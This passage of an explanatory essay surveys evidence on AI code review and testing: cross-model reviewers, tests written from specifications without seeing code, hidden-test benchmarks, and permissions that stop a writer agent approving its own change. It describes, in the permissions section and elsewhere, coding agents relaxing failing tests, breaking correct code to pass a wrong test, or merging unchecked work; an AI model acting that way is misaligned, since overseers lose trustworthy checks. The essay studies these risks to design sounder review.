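In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) gives a small demonstration that a model repeats its errors. paddo replayed real changes from a production codebase and graded each model's attempt with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same user-facing instruction in all four runs, at effort settings from medium to maximum, but Claude Sonnet never left it out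 in 80 runs. On another change, no model from any developer passed. The models made these errors when writing code, however, and a model that keeps making a mistake may still recognise it in finished code.

### Who recommends it

The UT Austin lecture that supplied the leaking cache example teaches that the agent that builds a change should not give the final judgment on it. Students get ready-made commands that let Codex request a review from Claude, and Claude Code request one from Codex. The lecture lists several common misunderstandings, including the belief that telling the reviewer the builder's diagnosis helps it check the fix faster.

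Companies that make coding tools also promote review by a different model, which suits their products. GitHub's Copilot offers models from several developers. OpenAI offers Codex as a reviewer inside Claude Code, a rival's tool, and each review counts toward the user's Codex limits.

CodeRabbit sells independent code review, and the company's article by Xu and Ye (2026), *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*, ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team. The article responds to SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor, a maker of coding tools, for $60 billion. Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, uses by default a model from the same family that generates code in Cursor, which Xu and Ye compare to grading one's own homework.

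Part of the evidence cited for this view is the 64.5% blind spot that Tsui measured, but that figure compares how the same models handled their own output and outside text. It supports moving the code to a new session and does not show that a different model is necessary. Buying review from a separate company does not guarantee a different model either, since that company's product may run on the model that wrote the code. CodeRabbit uses several models for each review, so they are less likely to all be the model that wrote the code, but one of them still could be.

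Anthropic's Claude Code team uses only Claude models for its AI code review. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process. One Claude agent reviews the patch in a new context before the pull request exists. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. Between June and September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. The process also includes tests, a separate security review and human approval for riskier changes, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the Claude reviewers. But they show that a team using only one developer's models for review can merge more changes without having to undo a larger share of them.

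paddo objects that votes from copies of one model are not independent, and backs this with his own logs. Over about five weeks, the logs record 51 reviews in which a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of these reviews, it found at least one serious bug that held up when Claude checked it against the code. Some changes went through several such reviews, and the serious bugs came from only about 10 changes. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timeout, and another let one user read another's files.

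The logs have no comparison group, because paddo did not have Claude review the same changes a second time. Any second review would probably have found something, especially since the Claude reviews ran at medium effort. Twelve of the 29 serious results came from one large pull request, and some bugs entered the code between the two reviews. paddo calls the numbers a signal and not a benchmark.

### Rubber Duck and the Codex plugin

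Rubber Duck is GitHub's second-model reviewer in Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reported its release in April 2026. At first it worked only when a Claude model ran the session, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for sessions run by GPT models and changed the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5.

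The rubber duck agent is named after the habit of explaining code to a rubber duck to notice one's own mistakes. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the main agent passes its current plan, design, code or tests to the reviewer, which can also read the rest of the codebase but cannot edit files. Copilot normally asks for a critique after planning a substantial change, during or after a complex implementation, after writing tests, or when it keeps failing. Users can also request one at any time. The reviewer sorts its findings into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions, and does not comment on style.

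If the two models disagree, the main agent decides what to do and shows the user a summary of the critique. The writer therefore controls whether a finding has any effect, and often whether the review happens at all. Copilot may also explain its thinking to the reviewer. The explanation can supply useful facts, but it may also include the kind of reassurance that made reviewers less alert in the experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

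GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. GitHub does not give the size of that gap. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that span at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

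In one test, the reviewer found that new code had stopped writing a database entry that three other files still read, which would have broken the email confirmation page without an error message. A reviewer needs access to the surrounding files to catch such a bug, but it does not obviously need different training. GitHub does not report testing Sonnet with a second Sonnet or with Opus as its reviewer, so the gain could come from a second look, a more capable reviewer or different training.

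OpenAI's *Codex plugin for Claude Code* gives the user more control. One command starts a standard review of uncommitted changes, or of a whole branch compared with the main version. Another starts an "adversarial" review, which challenges the design as well as the details. The user can focus the adversarial review on a particular concern, such as simultaneous requests. Both commands report findings without changing any code.

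The plugin also has an optional review gate. When Claude is about to finish, the gate runs a Codex review based on Claude's response, and if Codex finds problems, Claude has to continue. OpenAI warns that the gate can start a long loop between the two agents and quickly use up a user's allowance, and advises turning it on only when someone is watching. OpenAI publishes no measurements showing that the plugin improves results.

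### Song's reviewers from other developers

Song's October study compares same-model and cross-model reviews of the same work. It uses the 30 Korean pieces by Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, with 150 planted errors. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it. Song excluded 14 of these 540 sessions because the call failed or produced unusable output.

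Precision and recall in the table refer to planted errors instead of wrong patches, and all figures are percentages.

| Reviewer, in a new session | F1 with the request | F1, work alone | Precision, work alone | Recall, work alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the writer's model) | 23.8 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
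| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 23.9 |

The best cross-model score, 32.3, is not significantly higher than the 28.6 for review by the writer's model in a new session. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 saw the request as well as the work, while Claude did not see the request. When GPT-5.4 saw only the work, it scored 32.1, which is also not significantly higher than 28.6. Song cautions that this does not show the two reviewers are equal, because the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

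Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than the writer's model, so using a reviewer from another developer is not enough. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Flash was 8.3 points, compared with 1.5 points between new-session review and self-review. This suggests that the choice of reviewer matters more than the choice of session, although the difference between the two models would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

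The results for code alone are less favourable to cross-model review. On the ten code pieces, new-session review by the writer's model scored 40.7, compared with 37.2 for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8 without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors than the writer's model did (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error (35.6% against 46.9%). Some of the unmatched findings may have been real, unplanted defects.

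Song suggests that the writer's model may understand its own programming patterns better than a different model does. On the technical tutorials the order reversed, and every cross-model condition scored higher than every same-model one. GPT-5.4's overall lead with the request comes entirely from these tutorials, since it also scored lower than the writer's model on presentation scripts. The split is tentative, because there were only ten pieces in each category and no significance tests, but it makes the overall scores a poor argument for cross-model review of code.

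### What the second model adds

In the first run, two reviews found more errors together when one was by a different model. Of the 150 planted errors, a new-session review by the writer's model found 56 and a review by GPT-5.4 found 64, with both reviewers seeing only the work. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. Two new-session reviews by the writer's model together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 points is significant (adjusted *p* = 0.006, 95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points).

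These runs were among the better ones. Across the other combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so even the weakest mixed pair did slightly better than the strongest same-model pair. The matching program could have favoured one model's style of reporting, but Song did not measure whether it did.

But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two same-model reviews found together. The mixed pair may have done well because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. If so, two GPT-5.4 reviews should do about as well as one from each model. On the 29 pieces for which every necessary session succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points is not significant (adjusted *p* = 0.184), and its confidence interval of −2.1 to 10.3 is compatible with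 either a useful benefit from mixing models or none.

Song did not run a comparison that could separate the effect of different training from that of capability. One such comparison would pair the first Claude review with a review by a stronger Claude model that also finds about 64 errors alone. If that pair also found about 85 errors, capability would explain the gain, whereas a much lower total would point to the different training. Comparing two equally capable reviewers from different developers would also be a fair test.

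The overlap between reviewers' findings is also inconclusive. On average, two new-session reviews by the writer's model both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. The figure was 46.1% for the writer's model and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% for the writer's model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower overlap may mean that the reviewers have different blind spots, or only that one of them finds fewer errors. If one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds 20 of the same 60, their overlap is only 33%, even though the second found no new errors.

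GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 94 errors that Claude missed in the first run. It would have caught about 40 if the two models' misses were independent. This corresponds to a correlation *r* of about 0.31 between their misses, so the second model is useful, but its misses are far from independent of Claude's.

A third developer's model added almost nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found about 29% of the planted errors on average, caught only 2 of the 65 that both Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed. The errors left after two reviews seem to have been hard for all three models. Both leading reviewers were weak at finding missing functionality. Even with the request, Claude found 19% of these errors and GPT-5.4 found 21%.

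Song also tried the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public collection of model responses that people had checked for errors. Using a different model for the second review, rather than the same one again, changed the share of faulty responses caught by only 0.5 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. Where the mixed pair caught more faulty responses, it also rejected more correct ones, as a stricter reviewer would even if it were no better at telling faulty responses from correct ones. The models dated from early 2024 and the responses were not code reviews, so this is weak evidence about current coding agents.

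Giving one model different instructions may be a simpler way to get varied findings than using a second model. In a small security audit, Song asked three models to examine two programs as an attacker, a defender and a system architect. The findings overlapped by 23% on average when one model took two of these perspectives, and by 15% when two models took the same one. Changing the model produced more variety, but changing the instructions also produced a good deal. Song did not check whether the findings were real.

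### Calls, false alarms and disagreements

The second review takes time and money. Vaughan estimates that an ordinary cross-model review takes 30 to 90 seconds, and that a debate in which two models criticise each other's findings over three rounds takes up to about 21 model calls. GitHub says that an early critique can reduce overall usage by preventing failed attempts. The number of reviewers can also grow. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reports that Copilot now has a Max tier in which eight agents look for bugs and their findings go into a single review.

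A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 cross-model false alarms (9.4%) to such gaps. In 136 of these, the reviewer wrongly reported that a feature or tool in the work did not exist. A model whose training data did not include a recent library function may recommend deleting a valid call to it. Song classified the false alarms by keyword and nobody checked the results by hand, so the percentage is a rough guide.

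A reviewer's severity ratings do not reliably separate false alarms from real problems. Cross-model reviewers labelled 54.7% of their false alarms major or critical, compared with 28.2% when the writer's own model reviewed. In paddo's logs, about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong. An agent that accepts every finding can therefore damage correct code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a second model helps or does harm depends on which model writes the code and which reviews it.

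The findings therefore have to be judged. paddo asks Claude to check each one against the code, and GitHub leaves the decision to the main agent. In both cases, the model that wrote the code helps decide which findings to accept, and it may reject a valid one because of the same misunderstanding that caused the bug. Neither paddo nor GitHub reports how often this happens.

UT Austin teaches a stricter procedure. The reviewer receives a fixed copy of the change, read-only access to the current files, and instructions that include the acceptance criteria. It numbers its findings and grades their severity. The builder has to answer each finding exactly once by changing the code, investigating, acknowledging a minor point or disputing it with evidence.

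In the cache example, the reviewer reports that no test covers users at two companies who have the same user number. The builder replies that an existing test already creates user 7 under both companies and fails with the old cache key. The reviewer checks this claim in the next round. If a serious objection survives the last permitted round, the models stop and a person decides, so code is not approved just because the rounds ran out.

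The limit is useful because two agents can keep finding things to change. paddo set no limit, and on one pull request each round turned up more refund bugs, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes. A failing test can settle many disputes between the agents, but a dispute about what the program should do needs a different kind of evidence. When the reviewer considers the request itself unsafe, UT Austin has the models stop, explain the assumption and its consequences, and leave the decision to a person.

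## The view that checks must come from the specification

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman considers review without a specification circular, even when a different model does it. A model from another developer may have information the writer lacks, but it still needs a standard to check the code against. Zietsman proposes that teams write the specification first and turn it into tests that pass or fail without anyone's judgment. AI reviewers would then handle only what such tests cannot cover, mainly the structure of the code.

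Taken literally, the argument goes too far, because a reviewer usually has a ticket or at least a function's name to go on and knows how programs of that kind tend to behave. Zietsman tested the limits of this knowledge by planting bugs that break the conventions of a particular trade. In one trial, Claude reviewed five such functions five times each. It always found the bugs in the insurance, tax and aircraft maintenance functions, where the code itself looked suspicious. But it missed, in all five reviews, that another function interpolated interest rates linearly where bond markets use a logarithmic scale. Each time, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the code correct.

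In another trial, he used four reviewers, two of them built on Anthropic models. One function broke a hospital coding rule that an external cause, such as a fall, cannot be the main diagnosis, and none of the reviewers caught this in 20 reviews. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, but all five Claude reviews described the swapped figures as the official ones. So using a different model helped when that model happened to have learned the rule.

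Zietsman's scenarios, which a tool runs as tests, caught every planted bug. This was almost certain to happen, because he wrote them knowing where the bugs were. The trials are better evidence of what reviewers lack than of how many bugs a real specification would catch. They also suggest that a specification doesn't have to be executable to help a reviewer. In the first run of the interest rate trial, comments in the code stated the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because Claude was checking the code against them.

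### A discount on orders over 100

Suppose a shop's rule is that orders over 100 get 10% off, but the code also gives the discount to orders of exactly 100. Whoever writes the tests can work from the code or from the rule.

| Order total | The code charges | Test read off the code expects | Test written from the rule expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
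| 150 | 135 | 135 | 135 |

The code helps a tester choose inputs, while the rule gives the correct results. A tester who reads the code sees the comparison with 100 and may well think of trying an order of exactly 100. But this tester also takes the expected result from the code, so the test passes despite the bug and will fail if somebody later corrects it. A tester who works from the rule expects a charge of 100 and exposes the bug, but only if they think to try exactly 100, because tests with orders of 99 and 150 pass whether or not the bug is there.

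Tests that record what a program currently does are an accepted way to reveal whether a later change alters its behaviour, but they assume that the program is correct to begin with. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that people can misjudge such tests. A test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and runs the faulty lines, so it looks good to anyone who counts passing tests and covered lines.

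### Whether tests copy the code's errors

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much seeing faulty code harms the tests a model writes. The researchers used five models, most of them small or cheap, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model made ten attempts at each task in three collections of Python exercises. From the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, the researchers dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.

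The models then wrote tests in new sessions from the task description, from the faulty code, or from both. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults. Adding the code lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, from 9.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 18.2 for GPT-4.1-mini. Adding the description to the code raised detection by only 1.9 points, and the difference was not significant for any model.

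The tests written with the code in view ran nearly every line, as did the others. Tests written from the description often reached the faulty behaviour in fewer cases, yet they detected more faults. This suggests that the problem with the tests written from the code was their expected results, as with the order of exactly 100, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check those results directly. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not eliminate the difference in faults detected.

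The researchers also imitated an ordinary coding session, in which a model writes the faulty program and the user then asks it for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests that the model wrote in a new session from the description alone. Detection fell about as much when the model was given the code in a new session, so most of the drop seems to come from seeing the code rather than from staying in the same session.

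A new session may therefore help a tester less than it helped the reviewers in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, at least if the developer pastes in the patch and asks for tests. Unlike a reviewer, a tester can work without seeing the patch.

Even by the better figure, the tests missed three out of four faults. But these faults were hard to expose with the benchmarks' own tests, and the models were not the strongest available, so a current coding agent might do much better on an average bug.

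Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, tested stronger agents on 291 requirements from 13 real Python projects. Each agent received one requirement, the project's code and an implementation, and was told to treat the requirement as the standard. It had to write checks to reject a version that broke the requirement. The checks also had to accept the correct version and others that differed from it only where the requirement left a choice. No agent managed both for more than 63% of the requirements. The agents missed the violation in 18% to 35% of cases and rejected an allowed version in 15% to 27%.

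The agents in that test saw a correct implementation. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test on 100 of the requirements, showing the agents the incorrect version instead.

| Model | Violations caught, correct code shown | Violations caught, wrong code shown | Correct version rejected, correct code shown | Correct version rejected, wrong code shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% | 78% | 4% | 29% |
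| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 33% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 67% | 15% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | 44% | 0% | 12% |

All four models did worse, but in different ways. When an agent's own checks failed on the code it was given, it had to decide whether the code or the checks were wrong. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always attributed the failure to the checks, which helps explain why they caught far fewer violations. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nearly always attributed it to the code, caught almost as many violations as before. But their checks also enforced conditions that were not in the requirement, so they rejected the correct version much more often.

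This comparison is between correct and wrong code, so it does not measure what an agent would gain from seeing no code. It does show that telling an agent to follow the specification is a weak substitute for hiding the code.

### What the tester needs to know

Hiding the code achieves little if the tester knows no more than the writer did. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) varied what the tester received but never showed it the code. Two Claude models wrote 48 small programs from short tickets that left out details. One ticket described a function that keeps a number between two limits but did not cover the case where the lower limit is above the upper one. Thirty of the programs had bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the tests, and it wrote the same number in every condition but one.

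| What the tester received | Buggy programs caught, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The ticket and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The ticket and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The ticket and the specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket and the specification as a list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 |

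The content of the specification made most of the difference, and turning it into a list added a little. The specification's rules also reduced errors in the tests' expected values. On three trickier tasks, the tester told only to try edge cases got 3 of 36 expected values wrong, and its tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks. With the rules, it got none of 37 wrong and rejected no correct code. One task was to convert a positive column number into spreadsheet letters. Without the rules, the tester's tests always expected an error for 0, although the specification covered only positive numbers and the reference program returned an empty string.

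These results overstate the benefit of a separate tester, because the writer never received the rules either. The specification helped the tests largely because it contained information missing from the ticket. A developer who has a list of rules can give it to the writer, and the main comparison does not show how many bugs would then remain for the tests to find. On eight other tasks, where the ticket fully described the problem and the algorithm was the difficult part, the models made no errors in 45 valid attempts.

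Haeri and Ghelichi also damaged the specifications on purpose. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 bugs instead of 30, but the remaining tests were all correct. When they added a wrong rule that endorsed the bug, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rule was there too, but 15 of the 87 tests now expected the wrong result and would reject correct code.

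There is also a little evidence from real bugs. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models a plain requirement for each of ten bugs in a Java library, without the source code. The models' expected results were closer to the requirement than to the behaviour of the program under test, though they varied a good deal between bugs and between models. Ma wrote each requirement by comparing the buggy code with its fix, so every requirement covered the point that mattered, which one written before the bug was discovered might not do.

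### How much a suite written from the specification catches

A good specification doesn't guarantee good tests. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line programs from a detailed specification alone. They measured each suite against an average of 74 mutants, which are copies of the correct program that each break one requirement.

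Claude Opus 5 did best, but its test suites caught only 55.5% of the mutants, even though about 96% of its tests passed on the correct program and so few had wrong expectations. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models caught less than 40%. Yet the programs that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote from the same specifications passed more than 90% of the reference tests. Both models could interpret the specifications well enough to build the software, but they did not test it thoroughly.

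Many of the suites left out the inputs that would have exposed the fault. One specification requires a search command to accept several files, and a mutant ignores every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the mutant. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed it, just as a tester of the discount rule might try only orders of 99 and 150.

Letting GPT-5.6 Sol also run the correct program raised its share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants it caught stayed at about 38%. Running a correct program can therefore fix wrong expectations in the tests without helping them catch more mutants. An older paper, *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), found mixed results even for validity. GPT-4o made fewer errors in its tests when it worked from a description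 than from correct code, while Amazon Q made more.

The mutants were probably harder to catch than ordinary bugs, since most of them failed only one reference test. But the specifications were also unusually good. Egashira and colleagues had refined them until few test failures came from unclear wording, and a typical one ran to more than 5,000 words. When they replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' own documentation, the share of mutants that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A team that wants to derive its checks from the specification may therefore have to write a long, detailed one first.

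### Tests by the writer's model or by another

If a tester never sees the code, it may not matter whether the same model wrote that code. There is little evidence on this, and much of it compares the wrong things.

According to *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' solutions scored up to 40% higher on tests written by the same model than on the reference tests. When the model supplied only random inputs and the expected results came from a correct solution, the difference was at most 5%. Much of the larger difference could be due to models writing wrong expected results that match their wrong code, although the inputs differed too. Neither comparison measured whether another model's tests would have been stricter.

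*CodeBenchGen* (2024) reported an early sign that tests by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might favour the model that wrote them. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues looked for the same bias with newer models and did not find it. They used property-based tests, which try many inputs to check a rule that should always hold, such as that a discount never raises the price. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that had passed ordinary unit tests failed one of these. The researchers had several models write the tests in turn and concluded that favouritism did not explain the failure rates.

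*DevBench* (2026) also found no significant advantage for models from the same developer as the model that generated a benchmark's tasks. This question is related, but the generating model was not testing its own code.

Xu and Ye of CodeRabbit cite a much larger effect, from an analysis in which generated code passed 9 to 17 percentage points more often when models of the same family tested it than when the testing was independent. They don't name the analysis or the models, or say whether the independent tests came from people, another developer's model or a benchmark. The figure should not be treated as evidence until someone identifies the study behind it. Even then, a higher pass rate would not prove that the tests were lenient, because tests from another source could expect wrong results more often and so reject more correct code.

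Pooling tests from several developers' models helps a little. Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites written by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which raised the share of mutants caught from 54% for Claude alone to 59%. If the three models had missed mutants independently, the pooled suites would have caught roughly 80%. The shortfall may come from shared habits or from some mutants being hard for any tester to catch. Either way, the evidence for hiding the code from the tester is much stronger than the evidence for using another developer's model.

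### Pipelines that keep testing apart from coding

AgentCoder (Huang et al., 2023) was an early system built on this idea. One agent writes the program from the task description, and another writes tests from the same description without seeing the program. A script runs the tests and returns any errors to the first agent, which revises the program. Both agents can be the same model with different prompts, so the separation comes from the information each one is given.

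Haeri and Ghelichi's pipeline follows a similar order but gives the tester more information. The writer gets the ticket, while the tester also gets the rules. A repair model then receives descriptions of the failed tests and edits the code. The result counts as correct if it passes a set of hand-written tests that no model sees.

Some teams go further and give the tests to the writer before it starts. For *Tests as Prompt*, Cui (2025) built 1,000 small web programming tasks in which the tests were the whole assignment. The best of the older models tested, o1-preview, passed 95.2% of the tasks at the first attempt, but only 65.2% when two features were combined in one task. In one failure, it overlooked a test that required an error message for a server fault. Tests make an assignment precise, but once the writer has built its code to pass them, passing is weak evidence that the code handles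 cases they leave out.

Hidden tests avoid this problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) describe a benchmark in which the writer never sees the tests. They took 280 stretches of history from 140 open-source Python projects and turned each into a chain of 20 requests. A model wrote the specification for each request from the tests the project's developers had added, not from their code. The agent receives the specification and the project as its earlier work left it. It can write and run its own tests, and submits when it thinks it has finished. A grader in a separate container then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. In the basic version, the agent never learns the result, and the next request begins in a new session.

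| Pipeline | What the writer sees | Where the tests come from | What comes back after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCoder | the task description | an agent that sees the description but not the code | the errors from the failed tests |
| Haeri and Ghelichi | the ticket | a model that sees the ticket and the rules but not the code | descriptions of the failed tests |
| Cuadron and Gupta | the specification and the project | the project's developers | nothing, a bare "verification failed", or the names of the failed tests |

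On average, the ten agents in the benchmark left the project passing every hidden test in 51% of chains. Much of the shortfall comes from the length of the chain, since an agent that completes 95% of single requests would get through 20 of them without a failure only 36% of the time. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

Hiding the tests also keeps useful information from the writer. When the grader reported only that a request had failed verification and allowed one repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. In a closer study of two models, repeating that bare message helped less and less, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds. One round of naming the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. A team could name the failed tests during repair and keep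 another set hidden for the final decision, as Haeri and Ghelichi do. Whether the writer can also edit the tests is a question of permissions, which is part of the argument about who may approve a change.

Some wrong tests seem tolerable in such a pipeline. Cuadron and Gupta had the grader reject correct work at random for two of the models, and about 98% of the needless repairs that followed left the work passing. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the feedback's benefit. Random rejections do less harm than a wrong test, though, because a wrong test rejects the same correct behaviour every time until the writer breaks the code to pass it.

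The benchmark's hidden tests came from people who had already built the feature. A team building something new will lack that advantage, and if a model writes its tests, the suites will have the gaps that Egashira and colleagues found.

### When writer and tester misread the same sentence

The main objection to this view is that the checker still has to interpret the specification. A model that takes "orders over 100" to include 100 when it writes the code may read the phrase the same way when it writes the tests, and then the tests will miss the mistake even if the code is hidden from it. The wording may also leave something open, such as whether the total includes delivery.

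In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests written from the description alone missed about 75% of faults in programs written from that same description. Some of these misses probably occurred because the description was misread the same way both times. Others must have come from tests that never reached the fault, and the published rates do not separate the two causes cleanly.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, 2026) tried to make a model less likely to repeat its own misreadings. They worked with formal specifications, which state the required behaviour in logic so that a program called a solver can check whether two of them mean the same thing. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. When a model wrote 30 specifications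 for this task, the most common version appeared 8 times and wrongly allowed −1 for every list. The correct version appeared 5 times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

Their method uses an algorithm to cut such drafts into fragments, which become the vocabulary of two small formal languages. The algorithm chooses the cuts so that a draft has a different structure in each language, and the model cannot translate between them just by swapping symbols. The model then writes the specification separately in each language, and the system accepts it only if the solver proves that the two versions are equivalent.

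Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications had the same wrong meaning, averaged over three model settings. On HumanEval+, a collection of short Python tasks, this happened in 25.23% of pairs when both specifications were written in one ordinary formal language, and in 21.88% when they were written in the two constructed languages. On the harder LiveCodeBench tasks, the rate fell from 10.07% to 5.72%. Changing the form of the specification removed about an eighth of the shared misreadings on HumanEval+ and over two fifths on LiveCodeBench. The rest remained partly because both languages are derived from the same drafts, so a misreading in all the drafts ends up in both.

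The method also accepted far fewer specifications than voting did. It accepted one for about 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, whereas voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. Many of the specifications that voting accepted must have been wrong, because for most tasks the drafts did not include a correct one. A method that leaves most tasks unresolved is of limited use by itself, but it can show a developer where to look. For example, one task asked whether any rotation of one word appears inside another, without mentioning empty words. In one language, 8 of 10 specifications gave one answer for an empty word, and in the other language all 10 gave the opposite answer. Because the model was mostly consistent within each language, only comparing the two showed that the user needed to decide how to treat empty words.

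These figures describe pairs of formal specifications written by small models, so they don't measure agreement between a program and its tests. They do show that one model's misreadings vary from one reading to the next but are still correlated. A second reading in another form is therefore somewhat useful, but it doesn't replace a person who knows what was meant.

### What tests cannot capture

Some requirements are hard to test even when everyone understands them. Zietsman points to faults that depend on the running system, such as colliding requests, a network that fails halfway, or slow performance on particular hardware. A test can sometimes provoke these, but monitoring the live system is often more practical. Other faults are in the structure of the code. A change can pass every test and still duplicate an existing function, or leave a migration half finished so that old and new designs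 coexist. Tools can enforce written rules about structure. For the rest, Zietsman wants a reviewer that can read the whole codebase, and he assigns this job to AI review.

A test also cannot reveal that the rule is wrong. If the shop meant to reward orders of 100 and above but the manager wrote "over 100", tests written from the specification will enforce the wrong policy. Reference programs that researchers treat as correct can be wrong too. Holloway and colleagues checked the failures of their property-based tests by hand and found that 26% exposed real bugs in the benchmarks' own solutions. Correcting a specification that is wrong in this way requires people who know what the software is for, or complaints from its users.

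The experiments so far leave it uncertain how far the tester should be separated from the writer, because each varies only some of the ways to separate them. A more decisive experiment would use faults that current agents make in real projects and give the writer and tester the same specification. It would separately vary whether the tester sees the code, whether it works in a new session and whether it is a different model, and count both the faults caught and the correct changes rejected.

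The missed faults should also be sorted by cause. If the tests mostly failed to try the right input, the same model could write more tests, perhaps choosing inputs after looking at the code, while a session that has seen only the specification supplies the expected results. If the tests tried the right input but expected the wrong result even with the code hidden, more tests by the same model would repeat the error, so a different model or a person would have to read the specification.

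## The view that the writer must not be able to approve its own change

A good specification and a hidden set of tests protect a project only if the writer cannot change them or merge code that hasn't been checked against them. A new session, a different model and tests written without seeing the code all separate the checker's judgment from the writer's, to get a better or more independent second opinion. Separating authority means setting permissions so that the writer cannot approve its own change. A reviewer may find the leaking cache and describe it clearly, but the leak will still reach customers if the writer is allowed to ignore the report and merges anyway.

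### Who may edit, approve and merge

The four rights that matter here are editing the code, editing the tests that the merge depends on, approving a change, and merging it. On a platform such as GitHub, these rights belong to accounts, and an agent can do whatever its account can do. The table compares two pipelines, each with a writer agent and a reviewer agent.

| Right | Loose pipeline: writer | Loose pipeline: reviewer | Strict pipeline: writer | Strict pipeline: reviewer |
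| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the code | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Edit the required tests | yes | no | no | no |
| Approve | no | yes | no | yes |
| Merge | no | yes | no | no |

The loose pipeline does not fully separate the duties, even though the writer cannot approve anything. If the reviewer notices that the cache key is wrong and pushes its own correction instead of sending the patch back, it can then approve and merge code that no other agent or person has seen. The writer can also relax a failing test, and a reviewer that trusts the test results will probably approve the patch.

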